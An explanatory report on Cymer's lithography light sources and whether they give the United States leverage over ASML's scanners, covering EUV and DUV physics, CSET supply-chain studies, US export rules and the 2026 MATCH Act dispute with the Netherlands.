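# Cymer and lithography light sources as chokepoints for AI compute

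## How lithography light sources work and who makes them

Cymer, a company in San Diego, California, builds light sources for lithography, the chipmaking step that uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Since 2013 it has belonged to ASML, a Dutch company that makes most of the world's lithography machines and all of the most advanced ones. The chips that train and run the leading AI systems depend on those machines, which is why the machines interest people who work on compute governance, the study and practice of steering AI development through access to computing power ("compute"). Many of these analysts regard lithography as a chokepoint, an essential input that only a few suppliers in a few countries can provide. A separate question is whether the light source, which an American subsidiary makes, gives the United States its own leverage over machines that a Dutch company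 sells. The answer depends a good deal on what the source does and who builds each part of it.

### Why AI chips need short wavelengths

An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Its speed depends on how many transistors fit on it, and its running cost depends on how much energy each transistor uses. Both improve as transistors shrink. Chipmakers call each manufacturing generation a node, such as 7 nm, and a smaller number means denser chips. Chips from an older node can do the same arithmetic, but the work takes more chips and more electricity, and the difference becomes very large across a data centre. All of the most advanced AI chips contain circuits printed with extreme ultraviolet light, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown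 University.

The printing resembles photography. A machine called a scanner sends light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and projects a reduced image onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, the photoresist. The chipmaker repeats this dozens of times, layer upon layer. How fine the pattern can be follows from a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

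The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in the densest pattern the machine can print. The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics collect and focus. The coefficient k1 covers everything else in the process. Engineers can lower it through better mask and illumination design, though ASML puts its physical limit at 0.25.

Two kinds of scanner matter most for advanced chips. ArF immersion is the most advanced form of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography: it uses 193 nm light from an argon fluoride laser and focuses it through a layer of water, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm and, in the standard machines, an aperture of 0.33. With k1 at 0.3 for both:

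- ArF immersion: 0.3 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm
- EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

The wavelength falls by a factor of 14, but EUV gives back a factor of four in aperture, so the net gain is about three and a half. A better process cannot close that gap in a single exposure. Even at the floor of 0.25, ArF immersion would reach only about 36 nm, and ASML's *Light & lasers*, an explainer on the company's website, gives 38 nm as the smallest feature for argon fluoride systems. (Node names are labels and not measurements, which is why a machine with a limit of 12 nm can print a "7 nm" chip.)

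Chipmakers can narrow the gap by multipatterning. They split a dense layer into several sparser patterns, each coarse enough for the scanner to resolve, and print them one after another so that the lines of each exposure fall between those of the last. In principle, two exposures bring 43 nm down to about 21 nm, and four to about 11 nm. Every extra exposure takes scanner time, needs another mask and more photoresist, and adds another chance of misalignment or defects. VerWey cites an estimate by ASML that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. ASML has an interest in that comparison because it sells the EUV machines, but few would dispute that EUV takes fewer steps. Chipmakers without EUV can therefore still reach 7 nm, but the process is slow and expensive.

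### Inside the two kinds of source

The light source in a DUV scanner is a gas laser. An electric discharge passes through a gas mixture containing argon and fluorine, which do not normally combine, and makes them form molecules that exist only in an excited state. When these molecules break apart, they release ultraviolet light. The choice of gases determines the wavelength. Argon fluoride produces light at 193 nm, and krypton fluoride, used in an older type of DUV machine, produces light at 248 nm. The laser beam itself prints the chip, with only lenses, mirrors and the mask between the laser and the wafer.

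EUV works differently, because no laser in the machine emits light at 13.5 nm. The source makes that light indirectly:

1. A generator ejects droplets of molten tin, about 25 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse hits each droplet in flight and flattens it into a pancake.
3. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser turns the pancake into a plasma. It strips up to 13 electrons from each tin atom, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, and the hot plasma radiates over a broad spectrum that includes 13.5 nm.
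4. A mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight, the collector, gathers the light, filters it roughly and focuses it towards the scanner's optics.

The cycle repeats about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so it travels to the wafer entirely through a vacuum, reflected by mirrors that each absorb some of it.

Those losses are severe. The drive lasers reach up to 40 kilowatts, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, while current sources emit hundreds of watts of EUV light. Very little of that light reaches the wafer. Laser Focus World's *The secret of EUV generation* (2017) cites a calculation by engineers at ASML and Cymer that a scanner printing 100 wafers an hour needs a little over half a watt at the wafer, which requires more than 200 watts from the source.

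### Why power sets the pace

Photoresist needs a fixed dose of light to record a pattern. A weak source delivers that dose slowly, so the scanner must expose each part of the wafer for longer and finishes fewer wafers per hour. The number of wafers per hour determines whether a factory can make money with a machine that reportedly cost $350 million in 2023.

In figures ASML (2012) reported in October 2012, each watt of EUV source power corresponded to roughly 0.6 wafers an hour. Cymer's sources were running at up to 11 watts in customers' factories, which allowed up to seven wafers an hour. The two companies had sustained 30 watts in the laboratory, enough for 18 wafers an hour on the next model, and their production target was 105 watts, or 69 wafers an hour.

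ASML's latest EUV source, announced in February 2026, produces 1,000 watts, but it is so far a proof of concept and not part of any machine on sale. *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (Evertiq, 2026), which draws on Reuters interviews, reports that this is up from 600 watts and is expected to raise throughput from 220 wafers an hour to 330 by 2030. The new source doubles the number of droplets to about 100,000 a second and, by heise online's count, fires 300,000 laser shots a second, or three per droplet. By these numbers, each watt now yields only about a third of a wafer an hour, presumably in part because the scanner also spends time moving and exchanging wafers, which brighter light does not speed up. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) concludes that source power will no longer be the limit on throughput.

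ASML does not seem to be looking for a different kind of light source. In September 2026 it passed over a particle-accelerator technology backed by Elon Musk and stayed with tin plasma, according to Shilov's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (2026).

### Who makes what

| Company | Home | Part in a DUV scanner | Part in an EUV scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymer | San Diego, US (owned by ASML) | Complete light source | Light source, except the drive laser and some other bought-in parts |
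| Gigaphoton | Japan | Complete light source | None in ASML's machines |
| TRUMPF | Germany | None | Carbon dioxide drive laser |
| Zeiss | Germany | Lenses and other optics | Mirrors |
| ASML | Netherlands | Design, integration, sale | Design, integration, sale |

ASML is mainly an integrator, reportedly making only 15 per cent of an EUV machine in-house and buying the rest from some 5,000 suppliers. Zeiss has provided the optics for every ASML system since the late 1980s, according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*.

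In DUV, Gigaphoton competes with Cymer in argon fluoride and krypton fluoride lasers, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon compete with ASML in scanners, though VerWey puts Japanese companies at only about 10 per cent of the lithography market. EUV has no second supplier. Canon had abandoned it by 2009, and Nikon did so in 2011.

The EUV source is a joint product of Cymer, an American subsidiary, and TRUMPF, an independent German company, and neither could deliver it alone. TRUMPF supplies a laser that emits infrared light, which could not print a fine pattern. The laser strikes the tin, and the resulting plasma emits the EUV light, as TRUMPF itself explains. Cymer builds the source around that laser, which produces the tin droplets, times the pulses to hit them and collects the light from the plasma. Writers often disagree over which company "makes the EUV light". *Trumpf builds EUV moat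 with 40 years of chip tech* (Kuo, 2026) calls TRUMPF a supplier of laser light sources for EUV, and the supplier table in VerWey's brief lists both companies under "laser". The argon fluoride source is entirely Cymer's own product, so the phrase "the American light source" may be accurate for argon fluoride scanners but misleading for EUV scanners.

### From American laboratories to a Dutch owner

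Much of the early research behind EUV was American, but Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, presented early images in 1986 to an audience that largely disbelieved them. That year, reviewers for the US government dismissed a proposal from AT&T's Bell Laboratories. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory took up the idea in 1988, and by the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories and Bell Laboratories had demonstrated the first system with a laser-plasma source, the predecessor of the present design.

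When the Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme, the chipmaker Intel stepped in, forming EUV LLC in 1997. The consortium committed $250 million to the national laboratories. The US government kept Japanese toolmakers out, but ASML joined in 1999 after promising to build a factory in the United States and to buy 55 per cent of the components for its future EUV machines from American suppliers. VerWey argues that this promise guaranteed enough American content for US export controls to apply to the machines, though only controlled American content counts under the de minimis rule.

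The consortium ended in 2004 with a working prototype, but the light source problem remained unsolved. Intel had put $20 million into Cymer to keep its work going, but by 2012 the sources in customers' factories still gave about a tenth of the power that production required. In October of that year ASML offered €1.95 billion for Cymer, aiming to merge the two development teams and simplify the supply chain. It completed the purchase on 30 May 2013. The first products with EUV-printed chips did not reach the market until 2019, after what VerWey describes as critical help from TRUMPF. Surprisingly few scientific papers cover the source, given that it was the hardest part of the machine. VerWey suggests this may be because the companies kept their results as trade secrets. If so, a newcomer has less to copy than EUV's long public history suggests.

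The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security, approved ASML's purchase of Cymer on 3 January 2013, according to MLex's *SEC Filing* (2013), a summary of an ASML filing. The Justice Department's antitrust division approved it in April, as ASML (2013) announced. Neither notice contains any condition, on exports or anything else. The commitments that ASML did publish concern competition. When Japan's competition authority cleared the merger in May, ASML repeated that Cymer would supply all makers of lithography tools on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and that buyers of ASML scanners could still choose another company's light source.

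The announcements' lack of any mention of an agreement with CFIUS is weak evidence that none exists, because CFIUS does not ordinarily publish its agreements with companies. By contrast, when ASML bought the American toolmaker Silicon Valley Group in 2001, the public knew that the national-security review had forced ASML to sell the optics firm Tinsley. A confidential agreement over Cymer remains possible, but nothing in these notices points to one. The US government did not strictly need one, because US export law covers goods that leave a factory in San Diego, whoever owns it.

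### Component control and re-export control

The US government can use light sources as a policy tool in two ways, which discussions of Cymer often confuse. One is component control, an export control on parts meant to stop a country from building its own machines. For example, the government could refuse a licence to ship an argon fluoride laser from Cymer's San Diego factory to a Chinese company that is trying to build its own scanner.

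Suppose Cymer ships the same laser to the Netherlands, ASML installs it in a scanner, and a Chinese chipmaker orders the scanner. If the US government claims the right to license that sale because the laser is American, it is exercising re-export control, in which a country claims authority over a foreign-made product based on parts or technology it supplied. Here the control targets a chip factory that wants to buy a finished machine, and it most directly affects the government of an ally, the Netherlands.

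Component control fails if the would-be toolmaker can get a light source elsewhere, whether from Gigaphoton or a Chinese developer, so it needs Japan's cooperation for DUV and Germany's for the drive lasers used in EUV. Re-export control depends on how far American law applies to foreign products and whether ASML could avoid that law by using a part from another country. ASML could plausibly do so for DUV scanners, which it has kept compatible with other makers' sources, but it has no alternative to Cymer's source for EUV scanners.

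## Supply-chain studies and what they recommended

Studies of the chip supply chain look for chokepoints by dividing chipmaking into steps and recording who sells the equipment for each step, along with each seller's market share and headquarters location. Economists often combine the shares into a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints and industrial policy, gives values of 2,030 for chip-design software, 4,174 for the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip, 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the chip, and about 10,000 for EUV lithography.

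A monopoly gives leverage only if buyers cannot do without the product and cannot soon copy it. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, found that only the United States produced the machines that mark silicon wafers with identifiers. But the whole market was worth $500,000, and they thought that other countries, including China, could readily build such machines. In the accompanying policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) therefore looks for items that are tangible, hard to steal or copy, expensive, and dependent on know-how that people pick up only by doing the work. Khan also considers why there are so few suppliers, because high capital costs and economies of scale keep newcomers out and make a monopoly more durable.

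### From a "choke-point" to a policy

Saif Khan, the mapping's lead author, had made the basic argument a year earlier in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (CSET, 2019). He called lithography equipment the "primary choke-point" in China's AI chip supply chain and ranked deposition, etching and process-control tools as secondary. Only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the scanners needed for chips at 45 nm and below. He estimated that without foreign equipment, China's chip factories would eventually fall back to the 90 nm node at best, while leading AI chips typically required 16 nm or smaller. He thought China lacked practical know-how more than it lacked money, blueprints or machines to take apart.

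Khan listed the possible harms of controls: toolmakers would lose revenue at least for a while, some might move to countries without controls, as had happened after the United States restricted satellite exports, and China might retaliate. He left it to a later report to judge whether controls were worthwhile despite these harms. The brief does not mention light sources, and it describes the American role in lithography as research and development.

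The argument also depended on how much worse older chips would be for AI, which Khan and Alexander Mann estimated in *AI Chips* (April 2020). According to CSET's summary, older chips make AI work at least ten times slower and more expensive overall, mainly because of the electricity they use. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) gives the same factor of ten for costs over a chip's typical three-year life, and adds that a chip specialised for AI is a further 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training than a general-purpose one. Only the gain from smaller transistors depends on lithography, since a Chinese company could also specialise a chip for AI at an older node. A tenfold increase in costs would probably ruin a commercial AI developer, but a government with a narrow military purpose might pay it.

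*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), published jointly by CSET and the Brookings Institution, recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop granting licences to sell China lithography equipment capable of 45 nm or below. Khan and Flynn also found a loophole in the existing controls, whose wording covered all EUV machines but missed the more advanced ArF immersion scanners.

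Khan and Flynn calculated that such controls could cut China's share of world chip-factory capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent. Weighted by the number of transistors produced, the share would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent. These figures subtract all of China's capacity at 45 nm and below, so they assume that the controls succeed. The case that they would succeed relied on a further assumption, that Chinese firms could not maintain imported machines on their own. Khan and Flynn's precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that halted production after American export controls in 2018 led US and Dutch toolmakers to withdraw their support staff. But Jinhua was still installing equipment in a new factory, so its collapse is weaker evidence of how an established chipmaker with years of experience on the same machines would fare.

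### The lithography market in 2019

The January 2021 mapping has much more detailed evidence. The table shows Khan and colleagues' findings for the main types of scanner and for the older krypton fluoride (KrF) machines. SMEE is Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's main lithography company.

| Machine | Market in 2019 | Leading suppliers and SMEE | Chinese capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | $3.1 billion | ASML | None |
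| ArF immersion | $5.8 billion | ASML, Nikon | None, but a 28 nm tool in development |
| Dry ArF (without the water layer) | $0.78 billion | ASML, Nikon, SMEE | 90 nm tool, of limited use for mass production |
| KrF | $0.96 billion | ASML, Canon, Nikon, SMEE | 110 nm tool, of limited use for mass production |

SMEE was present in the two older categories, but Chinese factories were using its machines to package chips rather than print them. Khan and colleagues called EUV and ArF immersion scanners China's "top chokepoint".

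They also checked the alternatives. Electron beams can draw patterns as fine as an advanced scanner's, but they work without a mask and are far too slow for mass production. Nanoimprint lithography, which stamps the pattern from a template, could in theory be fast enough, but it produced too many defects. Copying an EUV scanner is difficult because it has about 100,000 parts, and a working prototype can still be years away from a machine reliable enough for a factory. The case for a chokepoint in 2019 was therefore strong on each of the method's tests: the scanners had few sellers, had no good substitute and were very hard to copy.

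### Three options for controlling equipment

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* proposed that officials refuse by default ("presumptive denial") to license exports of EUV and ArF immersion scanners to Chinese chip factories. Khan wrote that under the American policy of judging each case separately, officials typically approved licences and the controls had little effect. He wanted the producing countries to act together through a new forum, because the existing export-control agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia. He also allowed exemptions for American, Taiwanese and South Korean factories already operating in China.

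The brief offers three versions of a control on chipmaking tools:

- **Option 1A, lithography only.** The Netherlands would control EUV scanners, and the Netherlands and Japan would both control ArF immersion scanners. The United States would need only these two partners for the scanners themselves. A factory without scanners would also have little reason to buy the other tools on the same production line.
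- **Option 1B, everything except lithography.** This is the fallback if the Dutch refuse. The United States and Japan would lead controls on tools such as advanced etching, ion implantation and inspection equipment. Khan expected this to work for a shorter time, because China's toolmakers had better prospects there.
- **Option 1C, both.** By restricting its own companies' sales, the United States would give the Dutch and Japanese more reason to join. The wider control would also be insurance in case China concentrated its subsidies on lithography and succeeded.

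### How much each threshold would cost China

Any such control needs a threshold, the node at and below which China may not buy the equipment. Khan compared four possible thresholds. The cost ratios show how much more expensive chips just outside the control would be than 5 nm chips, which were then the most advanced. They come from the model in *AI Chips*, which adds the cost of manufacturing a fixed number of transistors to the cost of running them for three years.

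| Nodes under control | Key equipment | Cost of chips left outside, relative to 5 nm | Toolmakers' lost gross margin | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | ArF immersion scanners (predominant) | 25 times | $8.2 billion | Moderately effective in the near term, since China already had much capacity |
| 28 nm and below | ArF immersion scanners (required) | 13 times | $6.3 billion | Highly effective at least in the near term |
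| 16 nm and below | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $0.92 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | EUV scanners | Under 2 times | Minimal | Highly effective in the long term, but perhaps too limited to matter |

The estimates of lost margin answer part of the question the 2019 brief deferred. Khan started from projected Chinese spending of $13.2 billion on factory equipment in 2021. American, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94 per cent of that market and gross margins of about 45 per cent, so a complete ban would cost them $5.6 billion a year. He assumed that new factories elsewhere would take two years to replace the Chinese demand, which brings the total to $11.2 billion. About 56 per cent of the spending was for 28 nm and below, which gives the $6.3 billion in the table. He suggested that governments make up the loss with research funding.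 The estimates cover all factory equipment but leave out the cost of any Chinese retaliation.

Khan considered thresholds of 28 or 16 nm the most sustainable and 5 nm a fallback. However, controls on scanners alone can't distinguish well among these thresholds, because the same class of ArF immersion scanner serves every node from 45 nm to 7 nm. In practice, a government that controls only scanners can block either EUV alone or both EUV and ArF immersion.

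Only EUV was blocked when Khan wrote, because the Dutch government had decided in 2019 not to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. By his figures, this left China free to make 7 nm chips that cost less than twice as much as the best available. Blocking ArF immersion scanners too would raise that to between 13 and 25 times as much. So on CSET's numbers, the older scanner was the more important one to control. The gap is probably smaller than these ratios suggest, because the model draws on data from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and a Chinese factory that had to reach 7 nm by multipatterning would pay more. An EUV ban also becomes more valuable as the leading chipmakers move beyond 5 nm.

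### Why the chips themselves would still flow

Despite his severity towards chip factories, Khan wanted China to keep buying advanced chips. He would have broadly permitted exports for civilian use but denied chips to the Chinese state, the military's partners, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators. He wanted China to depend on foreign chips because this would give the exporting countries a say over dangerous uses, and because private Chinese spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year would help sustain American and allied chipmakers. Khan and Flynn had also warned that restricting chips before restricting equipment could push Chinese buyers towards domestic factories and help those factories grow.

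The brief also contains an early proposal for AI governance. Exporters would report who bought leading AI chips and how many, and governments could then deny chips to developers who built AI unsafely or for military use. Lithography matters indirectly here because it keeps chip production in a few countries, while the controls on AI developers apply to the chips themselves.

### Where light sources come in

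In an addition to option 1A of the brief, Khan asks the United States and Germany to ensure that they control exports to China of the inputs to EUV scanners, and he names light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. The stated purpose of this component control is to make it harder for Chinese firms to produce EUV scanners.

The brief's endnote 46 names Cymer, Gigaphoton, Zeiss and TRUMPF as the suppliers. The American control list and the Wassenaar Arrangement already covered "specially designed components" of EUV tools, so Khan urged governments to interpret that phrase as including sources, mirrors and amplifiers, which would require no new rule.

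Oddly, the brief's recommendation covers only EUV. In 2021 China was far from having a working EUV scanner, but SMEE was trying to build an ArF immersion machine, which needed an argon fluoride laser. The brief does not recommend that any government control those lasers. Such a control would have needed Japan's cooperation too, because the Japanese company Gigaphoton also makes them.

The light source also gives Washington little role in the brief's overall plan. An appendix lists the smallest group of countries that would have to cooperate at each chokepoint: the Netherlands alone for EUV scanners, and the Netherlands and Japan for ArF immersion. It has no separate entry for the light source. If the Dutch refused to cooperate, the main text would have Washington turn to American and Japanese etching and inspection tools. Only an endnote suggests using American or German parts to control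 re-exports of ASML's machines.

CSET's counting method partly explains this. Khan and colleagues assigned market shares by the location of a firm's headquarters, and they cautioned that this may not fully capture a country's strengths. That method counts the value of Cymer's sources as Dutch. ASML also makes the EUV sources for its own scanners, so there is no open market in them to measure. A study that ranks countries by sales of finished equipment will tend to miss an American contribution like Cymer's, even if the part is essential.

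### What compute governance took over

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists supply-chain concentration as one of four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. The other three are that large AI computing centres are detectable because they use so much power and space, access to chips is excludable because they are physical objects, and computing power is quantifiable. Concentration strengthens these properties because chips are easier to count and track when few companies make them.

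CSET's reports had focused on denying equipment to China. Sastry and colleagues discussed policies that could apply to any AI developer, including an international registry of AI chips, reporting by cloud providers and limits built into hardware. They did not recommend a particular policy and said they disagreed among themselves about which would be desirable. They were also more cautious about the supply chain, noting that concentration could change, that some analysts believed chipmakers could replace EUV with other methods at a significant loss of efficiency, and that export controls might speed up China's drive for independence. By then China had retaliated with controls on raw materials for chipmaking. In 2021 Khan had rated the risk from one of these materials, gallium, as only moderate.

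Their discussion of concentration names TSMC and its supplier ASML, the only maker of EUV machines. It does not cover the machine's components, and neither does most later work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on equipment such as EUV machines, along with inspections of chip factories and verified shutdowns. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, starts one step further down the chain, with the single company in Taiwan that manufactures almost all AI chips.

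*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes somewhat further. It proposes a system for pausing the training of dangerous AI models worldwide, which would include tracing critical components, as well as equipment and chips, through the supply chain. Light sources could be among those components. Because they are rare, inspectors could trace them to find out who is building scanners, a third use in addition to component control and re-export control. This would work only if Cymer and its competitors reported their sales and a country that wanted to avoid inspection could not build its own lasers.

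### How long a market share stays true

All of this work relies on data that goes out of date. The 2021 mapping mostly used data from 2019, yet *Artificial Intelligence* still cited it in July 2026 for ASML's complete control of EUV. That figure is still correct, since ASML remains the only seller. But a 100 per cent share doesn't show how far behind the nearest rival is, and a Chinese machine would not appear in the sales figures until someone bought it. CSET knew this and added separate forecasts, which generally estimated that China would need a decade or more to make competitive equipment.

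*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that rules relying on concentrated manufacturing have a limited window of opportunity, and that a system that ignores this depends on conditions its designers do not control. The paper cites one assessment that places China generations behind in areas such as EUV and another that finds some Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. Both can be right, because a company can design a good chip, or manufacture one at great expense, without the best scanner.

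Market shares also don't show whether a government has legal authority over a product. ASML would have 100 per cent of the EUV market whether or not American law applied to the scanners it ships from Veldhoven.

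## Law and cases: whether American parts give Washington control

Two American rules can require ASML to get a licence from Washington before it ships a scanner from the Netherlands to China. The de minimis rule applies when controlled American content exceeds a set share of a foreign product's value. Cymer's light sources matter for this rule because they are American parts inside a foreign machine. The foreign direct product rule has no percentage threshold and covers goods that a foreign company makes with American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from them. Under that rule, Washington could probably claim authority over a scanner with no Cymer source.

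### The 25 per cent threshold

For most goods bound for China the de minimis threshold is 25 per cent, and for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, it is 10 per cent. An endnote in Khan's 2021 brief lists the American content that can count towards the threshold: hardware that the foreign maker builds into the product, software that it bundles with the product, and technical data that it mixes with its own. Each item counts only if it would itself need an American licence to go to the same destination. So if Washington starts to require a licence for sending a particular laser to China, that laser also begins to count in every foreign scanner that contains it. This can bring the scanner itself under American re-export control.

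In an invented example, a scanner sells for $150 million and contains $30 million of controlled American content, or 20 per cent of the price. That is below the 25 per cent threshold of $37.5 million, so ASML needs no American licence. If the threshold were 10 per cent, or $15 million, ASML would need a licence for the same scanner, and at zero a single controlled part would be enough to require one.

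A part's share of a product's value is also a poor measure of how much the product depends on it. Khan relays a report that TSMC put the American share of its 14 nm chips at 15 per cent and of its more advanced 7 nm chips at 9 to 10 per cent, on a broad count that included American tools and software. On those figures, a 10 per cent threshold would have covered the older chips but perhaps not the newer ones. Similarly, a light source can be irreplaceable yet make up a modest part of a scanner's price.

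### The audit and the licence that lapsed

The one known attempt to apply the 25 per cent threshold to an EUV scanner began in 2018, after the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship one to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020). Two people told Reuters that the Commerce Department had audited the machine, and one said it fell short of 25 per cent.

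That result rests on a single anonymous source, and Reuters gave no breakdown by part, but Washington's next steps fit it well. If the machine had passed the threshold, the Commerce Department could have required a licence and refused it. Instead, American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology.

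ASML's export licence expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The government had its own legal basis for refusing, because the Wassenaar Arrangement covers lithography equipment. Reuters judged that the pressure appeared to have worked. A Dutch spokeswoman said only that her government had sovereign discretion over such licences, so how much the lobbying mattered remains uncertain.

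The audit also casts doubt on VerWey's argument that ASML's promise to buy most of its EUV components in America guaranteed American jurisdiction. If ASML kept the promise, much of what it bought must have been uncontrolled, or cheap relative to the finished machine. ASML could get its light source only from Cymer, but that did not give Washington a legal veto in 2019, and Washington got its way because the Dutch agreed.

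### Endnote 49

A year later, endnote 49 of Khan's brief suggested a way to do without that agreement. If the Netherlands refused to take part, the United States, Germany or both could control re-exports of EUV machines "under the de minimis rule" by controlling components such as light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. The endnote does not address the reported audit, although the brief cites the same Reuters article for the Dutch licensing decision.

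At a 25 per cent threshold, the proposal works only if controlling more parts lifts the controlled American share above that level. In the invented example, that would take more than $7.5 million of newly controlled American parts. It is unclear whether a real EUV machine could have crossed the threshold this way, because Reuters did not report whether the auditors had already counted Cymer's source. If they had, listing the source again would have changed nothing, and Washington would have needed a lower threshold or a different rule. The mirrors and laser amplifiers are German, so controlling them could not have raised the American share. Germany would have needed its own re-export rule to control machines containing them.

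Washington was already considering both alternatives. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was thinking of lowering the 25 per cent threshold in some cases. In 2020 the department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei with American tools, regardless of how many American parts the chips contained. TSMC, a large foreign manufacturer that used such tools, soon made plans to stop supplying Huawei.

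### How Washington rewrote the rules

In October 2023 the Commerce Department cut the de minimis threshold to zero for certain immersion scanners going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It defined the machines by overlay, which is how accurately a scanner lines up one layer of a chip with the layer beneath. The definition covered two of ASML's older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Dutch government had controlled the better models, the NXT:2000i and above, since that September.

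With a zero threshold, any controlled American item inside these scanners is enough to bring them under American law, regardless of the item's value. The rule names no specific part, so it does not establish that Cymer's laser was the item that did so.

The rule also exempted a machine from the zero threshold if the country exporting it had put it on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML announced that it would apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for licences to export the two models. Washington had held direct authority over them for about ten months. It gave up the licensing and gained an ally's controls on the same machines, though Dutch officials could now approve a sale that American officials would have refused.

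In December 2024 the Commerce Department issued a foreign direct product rule specifically for chipmaking equipment. It also covered machines that merely contain a chip made with American technology, as nearly every modern machine does. But the department exempted equipment exported from a list of countries that included the Netherlands and Japan, where advanced lithography machines are made. By Washington's own reading of its powers, little in American law now prevented it from requiring export licenses for ASML's scanners, but the department chose not to.

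### The MATCH Act

A bill now before Congress would largely remove that choice. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and three colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) in April, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Senate text works in stages:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make for themselves. Equipment qualifies if, when the bill becomes law, none of those countries makes tools as good as the market leader's in large enough volumes to meet 75 per cent of their combined demand. All immersion DUV scanners go on the list from the start.
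2. American diplomats press allied governments to refuse licences for selling this equipment anywhere in those countries, and for supplying or servicing tools at specified factories. Allies have 150 days to comply, with one possible extension of up to 90 days.
3. If an ally does not comply, the Commerce Department must impose the controls on that country's exports itself.

The countrywide ban does not cover existing foreign-owned factories in China. For the Chinese factories that the bill does cover, including all of SMIC's and Huawei's, servicing means almost any help, including repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates and even training.

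The bill would extend American authority to any foreign product with "more than zero percent" American content, or with a chip that was presumably made using American technology. It also allows the Commerce Department to control a machine indirectly, by "restricting the end-use of essential components". This provision fits Cymer best, although the bill does not mention light sources. Washington could let Cymer ship lasers to the Netherlands on condition that ASML did not put them in scanners for China. The covered facilities also include Chinese toolmakers, so the bill provides for both component control and re-export control.

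Supporters make one argument about fairness and another about maintenance. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) complains of an "Allied Asymmetry", in which allied companies sell China tools and servicing that American companies may not. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, points out that scanners need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and predicts that ending servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. FDD Action assumes, as Khan and Flynn did in 2020, that Chinese engineers could not keep the machines running by themselves.

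By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing but was not yet law. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that a plan to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill was under way by July. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, according to *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*, an article in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the White House could still press for changes.

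*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators kept the 150 days but softened the terms on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. The Senate text already required a licence, with a policy of denying every application, so the change presumably drops the automatic denial. The benefit to ASML would then depend on how the Commerce Department used its discretion.

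### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government lobbied against the MATCH Act in June 2026 and formally rejected it in November, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and the Dutch parliament sent Congress a letter of protest. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) described this as an unusually coordinated intervention.

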